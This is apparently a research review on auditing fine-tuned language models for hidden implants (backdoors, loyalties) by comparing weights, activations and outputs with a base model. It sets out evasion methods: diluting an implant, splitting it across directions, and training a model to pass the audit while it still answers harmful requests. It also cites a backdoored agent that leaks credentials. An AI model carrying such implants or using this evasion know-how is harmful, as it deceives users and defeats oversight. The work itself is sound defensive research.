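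It could still work, because later layers can respond to the pattern across all 4,096 outputs at once. An implant of size 3 already causes a shift along u three times as large as the typical shift from the noise. Training can tune the later layers to that pattern, just as an auditor who knew the direction could test for it. So at sizes from about 3 to about 64, the rest of the model could in principle pick up the implant's signal while a decomposition of this matrix would miss it. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether such a faint signal would change what a real model writes.

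The developer could widen that range by splitting the implant into several rules. If r rules of equal strength share a total size of s, each has a size of s/√r, and none of them emerges until s passes 64√r. With 100 rules, that is 640. The developer could also spread the push across layers, because all the layers add to the same row of activations and each of 32 layers could supply a small part. An auditor can respond by pooling the layers. The merged word lists of Petrowitsch and colleagues do this to some extent, because they favour words that appear in many layers. But their method decodes only the four strongest directions of each matrix, so pooling can't help a word until it shows up in those four directions in at least one matrix.

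### How training differs from random noise

The weight changes from real training are partly like the noise in the example. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a paper on restoring skills that fine-tuning has damaged, treats the weight difference as a few strong directions on top of a bulk that looks random. It bases this on a comparison with the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which describes the singular values of a purely random matrix.

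Two earlier studies cited in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) seem to disagree about how random the result is, but they decomposed different matrices. Biderman and colleagues decomposed the whole of a fully fine-tuned matrix and found much the same singular values as in the original matrix with noise added. The original weights can easily mask a small update in that comparison. Ryu and colleagues decomposed the update alone, as an auditor would, and found that its singular values were more concentrated than noise would give.

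There is a simple reason to expect some concentration. Zhong and Raghunathan work through the case of a matrix that trains repeatedly on a single input v. Each step changes the matrix by some column of numbers times vᵀ, so however many steps there are, the total has the form:

ΔW = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) vᵀ

where η is the step size and g is the error signal at each step. This is a single rule whose condition is v. Real training uses many inputs and adds up many such terms, and similar examples reinforce one another.

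This helps the auditor find an implant, since the developer has to train it on related examples. But ordinary training uses related examples too, so training on mathematics or politeness also produces strong directions, which the worked example left out. An implant that stands out from the random bulk could still rank fiftieth among legitimate directions, and an auditor who reads only the top four would miss it. The thresholds in the table are therefore more useful for comparing the tests than for predicting results on a real model.

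How concentrated the change is also depends on what the training teaches. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of removing facts from models trained on synthetic data, changed a single fact by full fine-tuning and found that fewer than 40 of a possible 256 directions accounted for 95% of the resulting difference. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) studied preference tuning, where the model learns which of two answers people like better. It found that a compact group of leading directions formed during training, but a substantial part of the change lay outside that group.

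Teaching a model multi-step procedures spread the change much more evenly across directions. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) decomposed all 252 weight matrices of a 3-billion-weight model that had learned travel procedures by full fine-tuning. On average, the 128 strongest directions held only 42.5% of the energy. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* also cites updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning that used over 99% of the available directions. However, even faint noise puts something in every direction, so a simple count of directions can be near its maximum while a few of them account for most of the change.

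A loyalty that makes a model name one airline when asked for a recommendation is probably closer to the single changed fact. If the model must instead work out what would help its principal in each new situation, the loyalty may be closer to a procedure, and the change to the weights could spread over many directions without the developer trying to spread it.

### Evidence from altered models

The studies so far measured how training changes weights in general. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested whether concentration can identify models that someone has altered for a particular purpose. The purpose was to stop them refusing harmful requests, and the usual technique edits the weights directly to remove the direction associated with refusal. Hurtado measured how much of each matrix's difference lies in its strongest direction:

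E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

This rank-one energy share is 1 if the whole difference is a single rule. Hurtado averaged it over the attention and feed-forward output matrices in the middle layers. Hurtado also measured how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless prompts remained along the refusal direction, relative to the base model.

The audit covered 57 public models with refusal removed and 37 with benign edits, mostly ordinary fine-tunes and merges of several models. Hurtado scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with refusal removed scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The energy share reached 0.90 on its own, the activation measure 0.84, and the two together 0.95. At the chosen threshold, the combined audit flagged 53 of the 57 models with refusal removed and 5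 of the 37 benign ones.

A high energy share does not show what an edit was for. When Hurtado used another edit to restore refusal in a model that had had it removed, the share was still 1.0. In the audit, flagging every model with a share of at least 0.5 caught 90% of the altered models but also 22% of the benign ones.

A low share is not very reassuring either. In the worked example, noise alone gives a share of 128²/4,096², or 0.1%. An implant of size 128, which an auditor could read fairly well from the strongest direction, raises the share only to about 0.15%. To reach 50%, the implant would have to be about as large as everything else in the difference. The share therefore shows whether one edit dominates a matrix. This is often true when somebody alters a released model and does little else, but less often when a company trains an implant during months of other work.

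Direct edits that remove one direction are also concentrated by design, so they are weak evidence about the effects of training. Hurtado's more relevant result comes from six ordinary full fine-tunes of Qwen models, in which the developer could have changed every weight in any pattern. The share stayed high in all six, even as the models stopped refusing. Six models from one family are a small sample, but they suggest that full fine-tuning doesn't spread a change of this kind by default. However, Hurtado lowered the share in a model trained specifically to evade the audit.

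Petrowitsch and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the same harmful-compliance backdoor with both low-rank and full fine-tuning. They expected the choice of method might affect the weight comparison in particular. The choice made little difference to where the refusal words appeared. With the J++-lens, the best refusal word had a median rank across layers of 2.5 in the fully fine-tuned model and 3 in the low-rank one. With the simpler logit lens, the ranks were 10.5 and 20.5, so the fully fine-tuned model was slightly easier to read.

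The comparison has two weaknesses. Refusal words ranked almost as high in the low-rank control, and the low-rank backdoor was the less reliable of the two. The whale and fixed-reply backdoors, all three made by full fine-tuning, are better evidence that full fine-tuning leaves an implant among the strongest directions. The J++-lens ranked the words that reveal these backdoors near the top for the backdoored models but not for the controls.

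Zhong and Raghunathan's results with their tripwire suggest the same. It worked well on all three backdoors they trained by full fine-tuning, in 45 versions altogether, and its one poor result was on a low-rank model.

One result goes against this pattern. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapted Zhong and Raghunathan's singular-direction method to pick out backdoored models among low-rank fine-tunes. Its average AUROC over four base models was 0.456, slightly worse than guessing, and supplying known backdoored models for reference did not improve it. The paper's own method, TRACE, reached 0.721 when given similar reference models. The adapted method differed slightly from the original, because the fine-tuning had changed only matrices that read from the activations, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan examine matrices that write to them. Even so, the result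 shows that an implant can be hard to recognise from the strongest directions of the weight change, even when the training method confines it to a few directions.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

If an implant sits in the strongest direction, an auditor may be able to isolate it by throwing the others away. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tried this. For each matrix, the auditor keeps only the first term of the decomposition and adds it back to the base model:

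W(truncated) = W(base) + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor then talks to the truncated model, hoping that training put the hidden behaviour in the strongest direction and the tendency to deny it in weaker ones. If so, the truncated model would still have the behaviour but would admit to it. A fuller account of the method, *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, calls this speculative, since there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate the two so neatly.

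The test used the 56 models of *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to confess it. The researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions, such as what quirk it might have but would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the attempt counted as a success if one of them was right.

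The success rate was 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it. It was only 18% to 38% for models that had learned from demonstrations (chat transcripts in which an assistant behaved that way), which is close to what auditors achieved without the method.

Part of the gap may arise because the test relied on asking models about their behaviour. A model trained on descriptions of its behaviour can repeat them, while one trained only on examples may have no description to repeat. Before any training in denial, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the demonstration-trained models 10.5%. Truncation can at best undo the denial training, so it could not have raised the demonstration-trained models' confession rate by much. The behaviour of some of these models may have been in the strongest direction all along, and an auditor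 might have detected this by observing what the truncated models did instead of asking them.

Another possible explanation, based on the weights, is that the demonstration-trained models' behaviours occupied several directions, in which case keeping only one would discard much of what the auditor was looking for. The researchers measured the stable rank of each matrix's difference, which is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction. For a single matrix, this is one divided by Hurtado's energy share. In a document-trained model that they examined closely, most values lay between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction held at least half the energy in most matrices. Values for the demonstration-trained models were less concentrated at the low end.

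All 56 models came from low-rank fine-tuning, so nobody yet knows how well the method works when training can use every direction. The method also worked poorly on a model with 52 hidden beliefs about automated graders, like the one in the Diff Mining test. With one direction per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the beliefs. With two directions it identified three beliefs, and with three directions it again identified three but also began to suspect that the graders were the common cause. This model's stable ranks were much higher than those of the AuditBench models, as expected if the 52 beliefs did not all fit into the same direction.

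## Does a large innocuous update hide an implant?

Companies rarely train a model on one thing at a time. A single update might improve its coding, add a language and change its tone. If the same update also contains an implant, an auditor who compares the model with its base always sees the combined effect of all these changes, most of which is innocuous.

The worked example of a thinly spread implant omitted the strong directions that ordinary training also produces. A second example shows how far those directions can lower an implant's rank.

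### How stronger changes mask a weaker one

Suppose the harmless part of an update changes one weight matrix, and the singular values of that change are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The developer also trains in an implant with a single condition and a single effect, neither of which overlaps with anything in the harmless part. A direction's energy is the square of its singular value, so an implant with a hundredth of the leading direction's energy has a singular value of √0.01, or 0.1. The tenth harmless value is also 0.1, so the implant would be about tenth in size.

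Petrowitsch and colleagues decode only the four strongest directions of each matrix, so they would miss this implant. An auditor who decoded the strongest twenty would find it, along with nineteen innocuous directions.

If the leading harmless direction has strength c and the implant has strength s, the implant's place is roughly c/s. Doubling the size of the harmless update therefore pushes the implant from tenth place to twentieth, even though the implant itself has not changed. How quickly the harmless values fall matters just as much:

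| Harmless singular values | Place of an implant of strength 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, … (falling as 1/k²) | 4th |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … (falling as 1/k) | About 10th |
| 1, 0.71, 0.58, … (falling as 1/√k) | About 100th |

A narrow update, whose values fall quickly, hides an implant poorly, but a broad one that teaches many unrelated things probably hides it better. In the update that taught a model travel procedures, the values fell more slowly than even in the last row of the table. The top 128 directions held 42.5% of the energy, whereas they would hold about two thirds in a matrix with 2,048 directions whose values fell as 1/√k.

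Directions further down the order are also harder to read, because their strengths are closer together. In the 1/k example, the gap between neighbouring values shrinks from 0.5 between the first and second to 0.009 between the tenth and eleventh. When two rules have nearly equal strengths, even a slight overlap between them makes singular value decomposition return two blends instead of the original rules. The auditor might then see the principal's name in two lists, weaker in both and mixed with unrelated words, such as those from a programming course.

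Reading more directions also creates more work. Petrowitsch and colleagues score 24 layers, with two matrices per layer, four directions per matrix and two signs per direction, which makes 384 word lists. Twenty directions per matrix would make 1,920. Their merged list ranks each word by its best position in any of a layer's lists, so up to 16 different words can rank first in a layer with four directions per matrix, and up to 80 with twenty. Far more words could then rank at least as high as the principal's name in the merged list.

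Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that comparing a model with its base shows what training changed, but that this alone can't establish whether the change is a backdoor. They expect that whale words would rank about as high for a model honestly fine-tuned to talk about whales as they did for their whale backdoors. Similarly, an auditor who found an airline's name ranked fifteenth would still have to work out whether the developer had put it there for an ordinary reason, such as a contract to build that airline's booking assistant.

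### Mixing unrelated text into the training

The arithmetic assumes that the harmless update leaves the implant's own change intact. The main mixing experiment in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* suggests that this assumption is often wrong for activations.

Minder and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B), each on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, on subjects such as cake baking, a Kansas vote on abortion and the approval of a drug. They kept the number of documents constant and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text, up to two web samples per document. They then applied the Activation Difference Lens.

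Even one web sample for every ten documents made the readable traces much weaker, and in Llama they fell to the baseline level. In Qwen, some relevant words remained at every ratio. At two web samples per document, steering with the activation difference produced text barely closer to the training documents than the baseline in all three models.

The agents that had to describe the training did poorly too. With equal numbers of documents and web samples, none averaged above 2, the grade for naming the rough topic. In the grading instructions' example, an answer of "business strategy" earns a 2 when the documents claim that productivity at Mercedes has risen and explain why. An auditor looking for favouritism towards Mercedes would learn very little from that answer.

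None of these mixtures was very dilute. With one web sample per ten false-fact documents, those documents made up 91% of the training texts, and in the most dilute mixture they made up a third.

Overfitting is a better explanation than masking, which can't account for such a large effect from so little harmless text. Minder and colleagues think the trace comes from overfitting, which biases the model towards baking whatever the topic. Mixing web text into the same training run penalises that bias, because it worsens the model's predictions on pages about football or tax. The model therefore learns to represent baking only when baking comes up.

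A follow-up test supports this. When Minder and colleagues repeated their replacement test on the most dilute models, it damaged predictions of the training documents about half as much as before. Those models had trained for three times as many steps and had moved further from the base model, which should have made the replacement more disruptive.

If stronger changes mask an implant, the auditor can read further down the list and sort more carefully. If mixing has removed the constant lean, sorting the same activations more carefully won't recover it, so the auditor needs a different comparison or text that brings up the right subject.

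Mixing in web text weakened the models' belief in the false facts. Minder and colleagues measured belief by averaging the results of three tests, in which the model chose between the true and false versions, answered an open question, or read a description of each version and judged which was more likely. Llama's belief fell noticeably as the web text increased. Qwen and Gemma showed similar but considerably smaller falls. Llama's trace therefore disappeared partly because Llama had learned less. Qwen and Gemma are better evidence that a model can keep most of what it was taught while its trace becomes harder to read.

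When Minder and colleagues trained Qwen on fewer false documents, without adding any web text, they found the same trade-off. The traces were weaker, but so was the model's belief in the documents' false claims.

They also retrained models on bad financial, medical and sporting advice, this time mixing in unrelated chat. The models still misbehaved outside the subject of their training, and how much they misbehaved depended far more on that subject than on the mixing. The traces became weaker, but agents that could see them still earned higher grades than agents that had only fifty prompts to work with. Dilution did little to weaken the misbehaviour here, but it also hid less than it had with the false facts.

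### When the harmless training comes earlier

Companies usually train in stages, so the difference between a model and its base may include both an implant and a large harmless update, even if they came from separate training runs. Minder and colleagues tested one such case. In most of their experiments, they compared a finished chat model with the same model after further training on false facts. This time they used the raw text predictor from before chat training as the base, so the difference included the effects of chat training as well as the false facts.

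The experiment tested five sets of false facts on two models. The traces were somewhat fainter, but the agents' grades did not differ significantly from those in the easier comparison. Chat training changes a model much more than training on 40,000 documents does, so it should have hidden the false facts if the total size of the change determined what stays hidden.

One reason chat training didn't hide the implant may be that it adds little to the constant shift this method reads. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models, with no false facts involved, and found no clear trace of the chat training. The one apparent exception was a single token position in Qwen, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "under the condition" and "on this basis".

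The order of training probably also mattered. The false facts came last, in a separate stage, with no ordinary text mixed in to counteract a bias towards them. In these experiments, mixing in harmless text during the same stage hid the false facts from the activation comparison, but a much larger stage of harmless training beforehand did not. Minder and colleagues did not test a large harmless stage after the false facts.

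They also looked at training of intermediate breadth. Other researchers had adapted Qwen2.5 VL 3B, which accepts images as well as text, to answer questions about medical, food or satellite images. This training left almost no traces. Even so, an agent that saw only the readout described the training better than one that had fifty prompts and no readout. An agent with both the readout and five prompts lost this advantage. It often mentioned the right answer after reading the word lists, then got sidetracked describing imaginary pictures to the two models and asking them to comment. A faint trace can therefore be useful, but an auditor may abandon the correct answer after finding it.

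### Output comparisons under the same mixing

Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on models with the same mixtures of false facts and web text. At every ratio, from no web text to twice as much web text as false facts, Diff Mining found a larger proportion of relevant words than the activation method, and agents given its word list earned higher grades.

The test covered only one model, Qwen3 1.7B, and one subject, cake baking. It also compared Diff Mining with the logit-lens version of the activation method, although Minder and colleagues had obtained stronger results with Patchscope. The size of Diff Mining's advantage is therefore uncertain, but some advantage makes sense, because its counts can register small, consistent rises, while averaged activations must contain a shift strong enough to decode.

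If training raised scores at random in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token would make the top 100 at about 20 of the 30,000 positions. In an undiluted cake model, the tenth word on the list made the top 100 at about 3,200 positions. If dilution cut that count by nine tenths, the word would still appear about 16 times as often as expected by chance.

The bigger threat is competition for places on the list, which only 100 tokens can make at each position. Masking works the same way for outputs. If the harmless part of an update raised more than 100 other tokens by a larger amount at every position, the principal's name would have a count of zero even though its score had risen. Kocher and colleagues saw a mild form of this. As they mixed in more web text, words about cake became less prominent and, in many cases, pornographic words rose. They suggest that the web text contained vulgar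 language and may have brought back words that earlier training had taught the model to avoid.

An auditor can count more than 100 words per position. Kocher and colleagues tried up to 5,000 on a model trained on half as many web samples as documents, and the results remained good. The same was true when they used only a few hundred texts, so the method had some margin at that level of dilution. They did not repeat these checks on more diluted models.

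### Separating one change from another

Once a list contains words from several sources, the auditor needs a way to tell the sources apart. The grouping variant of Diff Mining does this by filling a table M with the largest score rises, using one row for each position and one column for each token. It then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ W·H, where no entry of W or H is negative

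Each row of H is a group of tokens, and W records how active each group is at each position. Because no entry can be negative, the groups can only add to one another, which makes them easier to interpret.

Kocher and colleagues asked for five groups of tokens on the model trained on cakes and Python comments. Three were the baking, coding and capital-letter groups described earlier. The other two were lower-case word endings and unrelated words with the same spacing and capitalisation. The separation was not perfect, since "Cake" was also among the top ten tokens in the coding and capital-letter groups.

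This is encouraging, but both subjects were main parts of the training. The method chooses groups to keep the approximation's squared error small, so it prioritises patterns that account for much of the change. An implant responsible for 1% of the change would probably share a group with something larger unless the auditor asked for many more groups. The auditor would then have to interpret all of them, including those that only reflect capital letters.

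The 70-billion-weight Llama model with 52 hidden beliefs is closer to the case of a weak implant among many changes. If the training that implanted the beliefs was split equally among them, each accounted for about 2% of it, yet Diff Mining still recovered words connected to at least a third of the beliefs.

Some of those words barely showed up. "AI", which relates to all 52 beliefs, made the top 100 at 61% of positions, but "Kotlin" did so at only 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. By about the thirtieth word on the list, the figure was below 8%, and words such as "for", "in" and "to" appeared alongside "calcium" and "population". An auditor who knew nothing about the beliefs would have had trouble telling which of these words mattered.

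The choice of text mattered here too. When Kocher and colleagues used school mathematics problems instead of web pages, "odds" rose to fourth place. One of the hidden beliefs was about writing probabilities as odds.

But the beliefs diluted one another and all concerned what AI graders prefer, rather than being a small part of a large update about other things. The result shows that Diff Mining can recover several weak changes at once, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find one weak change among many strong, unrelated ones.

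### Does dilution weaken the implant?

Two studies of backdoors suggest that an implant does not need to make up a fixed share of the training data to work. If it did, a developer who added harmless data to hide the implant would also have to add implant data to keep it working, which would limit how far they could dilute it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, from scratch. They used proportionally more text for the larger models but inserted the same number of poisoned documents at every size, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked about equally well at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern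 with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and with one they added to a finished chat model by fine-tuning.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that carries out software tasks by running commands. Their backdoor made the agent send the user's credentials to an outside address while its reply mentioned only the work the user had asked for. They varied the numbers of poisoned and harmless examples separately over 161 training runs. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, and there was no steady trend with their share of the total.

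In that study, models trained on relatively few harmless examples were more likely to send the credentials when the trigger was absent, which would make the backdoor easy to notice. Adding harmless data could therefore make a developer's implant both harder to find and less likely to activate without its trigger.

These results seem to conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, who also added harmless text while keeping the number of implant documents constant, but found that Llama scored lower on tests of belief in the false facts. The type of implant may explain the difference. A backdoor depends on a distinctive trigger that the harmless examples lack, so training on them may do little to undo it, whereas a false fact has no trigger and the model has to apply it whenever the subject comes up. The way success was measured may also contribute. Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor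 as installed once it fired on most triggered requests, which can hide a gradual weakening that an average of belief tests would show. The difference could also be peculiar to Llama, a small model, since the false facts weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, describes its backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one trigger and one harmful action on one family of models. Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone. The speed varied between the three versions they tried, and they could not establish why. A developer who installs an implant early may therefore lose some of it over months of training on harmless data,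 but neither study measured the effect over that long a period.

If the number of examples is what matters, the masking problem becomes much worse as updates grow. Suppose the implant in tenth place keeps the same strength while the company uses 100 times as much harmless data. If the harmless change grows with the square root of the amount of data, as it would if each step moved the weights in a random direction, the implant drops to about hundredth place. If the harmless change grows in proportion to the data, the implant drops to about thousandth. Both figures assume that the implant's strength stays constant, which is untested because Souly et al. and Pallakonda et al. measured whether the behaviour appeared, not how large a change in the weights it needed as the harmless data increased.

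### The shares that nobody has tested

The experiments on reading an implant from a comparison all used implants that made up a large part of the training data.

| Test | What it compared | Smallest implant share | Result at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, Minder and colleagues | Activations | 33% | Traces close to the baseline, with a few relevant words left in Qwen |
| Cake facts, Kocher and colleagues | Outputs | 33% | More relevant words than the activation method found |
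| Whale backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights, activations and outputs | About 20% | Whale words first in the output list, and in the top four of the weight list with the J++-lens |

In the last row, two of the comparisons still worked even though four fifths of the training examples were harmless. This doesn't show that they would work after a large harmless update, because a harmless example dilutes the weight difference only if it changes the model. Petrowitsch and colleagues had a related Qwen model write the normal answers so that, apart from the backdoor, training would change the suspect as little as possible. This was sensible for comparing methods, but the harmless 80% of the examples therefore probably accounted for much less than 80% of the change. A company that taught its model a new language would produce a far larger harmless change from the same number of examples.

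In all five of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors, the implant made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. They acknowledge that its share could be much smaller in a realistic attack, in which case the strongest directions would mostly describe the legitimate training and the backdoor could rank below them. They did not test how any of the methods degrades as the share shrinks.

A major update can involve millions of examples, and a real implant could easily make up less than 1% of them. The experiments don't show whether the comparisons would fail gradually as the implant's share fell from 20% to that level, or stop working at some point in between. Extrapolating would be risky, because in Minder and colleagues' results most of the activation trace disappeared while the implant was still the largest part of the data.

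To fill this gap, researchers could keep the number of implant examples constant and add harmless training in steps until the implant's share was well below 1%. At each step, they would need to run all three comparisons and check that the implant still worked, so that they didn't mistake a weak implant for a hidden one. Lamerton and Roger have already trained three suitable models on a loyalty mixed into ordinary chat, but tested them only by talking to them.

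## Can training against the audit hide an implant from every comparison?

A developer who dilutes an implant by mixing it into a larger update gets whatever concealment the mixture happens to give. But researchers have published the comparisons described so far, so a developer who expects an audit can run them on its own model before release and keep changing the model until the results show no sign of the implant.

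A detector's track record is a poor guide to whether it will catch a model trained to evade it. A method that catches nine in ten implants when developers ignore it might catch none when they train against it, because they would not submit a model that had failed the test in private.

### Hiding from one kind of comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues made a second version of each of their backdoored models, designed to leave none of the traces on trigger-free text that activation and output comparisons depend on. The backdoor still worked in the second version of the music-triggered model, which brought up whales on 80% of new prompts about classical music and 1% of other prompts, about the same as the original version.

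Each cell below gives the rank of the best telling word in the original model, then in the prepared one.

| Comparison | Fixed reply | Whales, string trigger | Whales, music trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 / 5 | 28 / 17 | 62 / 23 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 3 |
| Activations, logit lens | 267 / 8,387 | 131 / 13,983 | 61 / 2,012 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 / 25,543 | 2 / 368 | 40 / 2,694 |
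| Outputs, Diff Mining | 2 / 789 | 1 / beyond 8,000 | 1 / 2,741 |

The output comparison no longer detected any of the three backdoors. In the two whale models, it ranked the whale words about as low as in their controls. The activation comparison also mostly failed, although the J++-lens still ranked a whale word 368th in the string-triggered model, compared with 5,324th in the control. The weight comparison was unaffected.

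The activation and output comparisons had found nothing convincing in the original harmful-compliance models, so the developer had nothing to hide from them. With the J++-lens, the weight comparison ranked a refusal word fourth in the fully fine-tuned version and third in the low-rank one. The low-rank result is weak evidence of a backdoor, because a refusal word ranked second in that model's control. The output comparison also missed a prepared version of the model that disparages Elon Musk, but the weight comparison detected it.

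The weight comparison found the word, which would help an auditor whatever the cause, but we can't tell how much the backdoor and the preparation each contributed. The comparison lists words that training pushed down as well as words it pushed up, and the preparation concerned the same words as the backdoor. Separating their effects would require a control that had the preparation but no backdoor.

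The test also gave the developer an advantage. Petrowitsch and colleagues prepared the models using the same words they later used for scoring, so their imagined developer knew exactly what the auditor would look for. They point out that other words connected with the behaviour may still show up. A developer hiding favouritism towards an airline would think of the airline's name, but might forget its hub city or frequent-flyer scheme.

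A low rank does not always mean that the trace is gone. In the fixed-reply model, the only revealing word was "hate", which ranked 789th. A given word would rank that high or higher by chance about one time in a hundred. An auditor who already suspected "hate" would therefore have reason to look further, but one with 200 suspected words would expect about two of them to rank that high by chance.

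Petrowitsch and colleagues also prepared two versions of the string-triggered whale model to evade the weight comparison, each in a different way. Both versions mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others. In the weight comparison with the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st in one version and 261st in the other. With the logit lens, it fell from 28th to 2,032nd and 3,007th. The output comparison still ranked a whale word first in both versions, and the activation comparison ranked the whale words at least as high as before.

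Each kind of comparison failed to reveal the whale words in at least one prepared model, but no prepared whale model escaped every comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that auditors should use weight comparisons together with activation or output comparisons. This is sensible advice, but they did not prepare any single model against all the comparisons at once, so their experiments can't show whether two disguises that work separately would interfere with each other when combined.

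### Hiding from a combined score

Hurtado came closer to that test, because the audit for removed refusals combines a weight measure with an activation measure. Hurtado trained one Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to pass this audit. The combined score flagged the model early in training but not later, when the rank-one energy share had fallen to 0.29.

The model still answered harmful requests. An automated judge rated its answers to all 20 held-out harmful prompts unsafe, and a search found stock refusal phrases in only 15% of answers. Its text remained coherent. It scored 58% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against the base model's 59%, and 51% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 57%. Hurtado describes these losses as comparable to those of public models with refusals removed, so the lower scores would not have revealed the disguise.

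The activation measure, which tracks how far apart a model keeps harmful and harmless prompts, might have exposed the disguised model. An untouched model scores about 1 and a model without refusals scores closer to 0, but the disguised model scored 1.82. Hurtado's audit counts only low values as suspicious, and an auditor who also questioned unusually high ones might have looked again. A developer who knew that high values would be questioned could presumably have aimed for 1 instead.

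One model is enough to show that a model can pass this audit while still complying with harmful requests. It doesn't establish a success rate, whether hiding the change would be harder or easier in a model a hundred times larger, or whether this model would have passed a comparison its maker had not prepared for. Hurtado's six ordinary fine-tunes did not escape the audit in this way, which suggests that doing so takes deliberate effort. The hidden change was a loss of refusals, which affects answers to a whole class of requests. Favouritism towards one company could be easier to hide because it changes less, or harder because it is tied to a specific name.

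### Undetectable compared with what?

Experiments can test only the disguises that somebody has thought of, so we also need to ask whether theory sets a limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of model backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

Such a result always concerns two groups of models, one clean and one backdoored. A test's advantage is:

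advantage = | P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) |

A backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in a reasonable time has a negligible advantage, meaning that the test's probability of flagging the backdoored model is almost the same as its probability of flagging a clean one. The second probability depends on which clean models the auditor might have been given instead, and how likely each one was. If that distribution changes, the same backdoored model can go from undetectable to easy to detect.

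Suppose honest training moves a certain weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and an implant moves it by a further 0.1. An auditor who sees only that weight, and who knows that half of all suspect models have the implant, can guess correctly 52% of the time at best. If the auditor can instead predict the honest movement to within a standard deviation of 0.01, the same 0.1 shift is ten standard deviations, and the auditor will almost never be wrong.

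An exact base model narrows the distribution by removing everything that the two models share. If the developer claims to have released the base model unaltered, the distribution contains one model, and a single changed weight disproves the claim. A backdoor added to a finished model might look like the product of clean training to someone without the original, but subtracting the original's weights could reveal it.

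If the developer openly trained the model further, the clean distribution contains every model that honest training could have produced from that base. The auditor knows where training started, but still has to allow for anything a developer might legitimately have taught the model.

Knowing the training process narrows the distribution much further. With the program, the data and the random numbers used in training, an auditor could repeat the run and expect the same weights, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. The random numbers matter because control over them can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* includes a case where the trainer must use a prescribed program on prescribed data and controls only the randomness, and the backdoor is still undetectable to someone who has the weights and the data. The proof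 covers a particular family of simple learning algorithms and doesn't show that the same is possible when fine-tuning a language model.

All of this assumes that the auditor has the genuine base. Hurtado tested two substitutes. When the auditor compared an altered chat model with the raw text predictor behind it instead of the correct chat model, the energy share fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the alteration. When the supposed base was a model with its refusals removed, the audit missed both models tested.

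*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that, under certain restrictions on training, a developer cannot train in a backdoor if the secret rule for which prompts set it off is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. The rule must reach the model only through the answers attached to the training prompts, so the starting weights, the settings and the random numbers must have nothing to do with it. A program that turns these labelled examples into a model that follows the rule is in effect a program for learning the rule, and an auditor with as many labelled examples could run it too.

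Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two kinds of secret rule and 10,000 triggered examples. With an easily learned rule, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions scored 85% to 93%. With a rule from a very hard-to-learn family, the models and the reconstructions both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

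According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor reaches the model by some other route, such as the weights or the randomness. Proof that a company had trained in the ordinary way on recorded data would close those routes. But the theorem is of limited help to a diffing auditor, because it is about reconstructing a rule from labelled examples of the trigger, which the auditor doesn't have. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can tell whether a backdoor exists, and a developer who controls all of the training doesn't have to keep to the one permitted route.

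### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Judging one input at a time is easier than judging a whole model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines the easier task as a game. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions the model comes from.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
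2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

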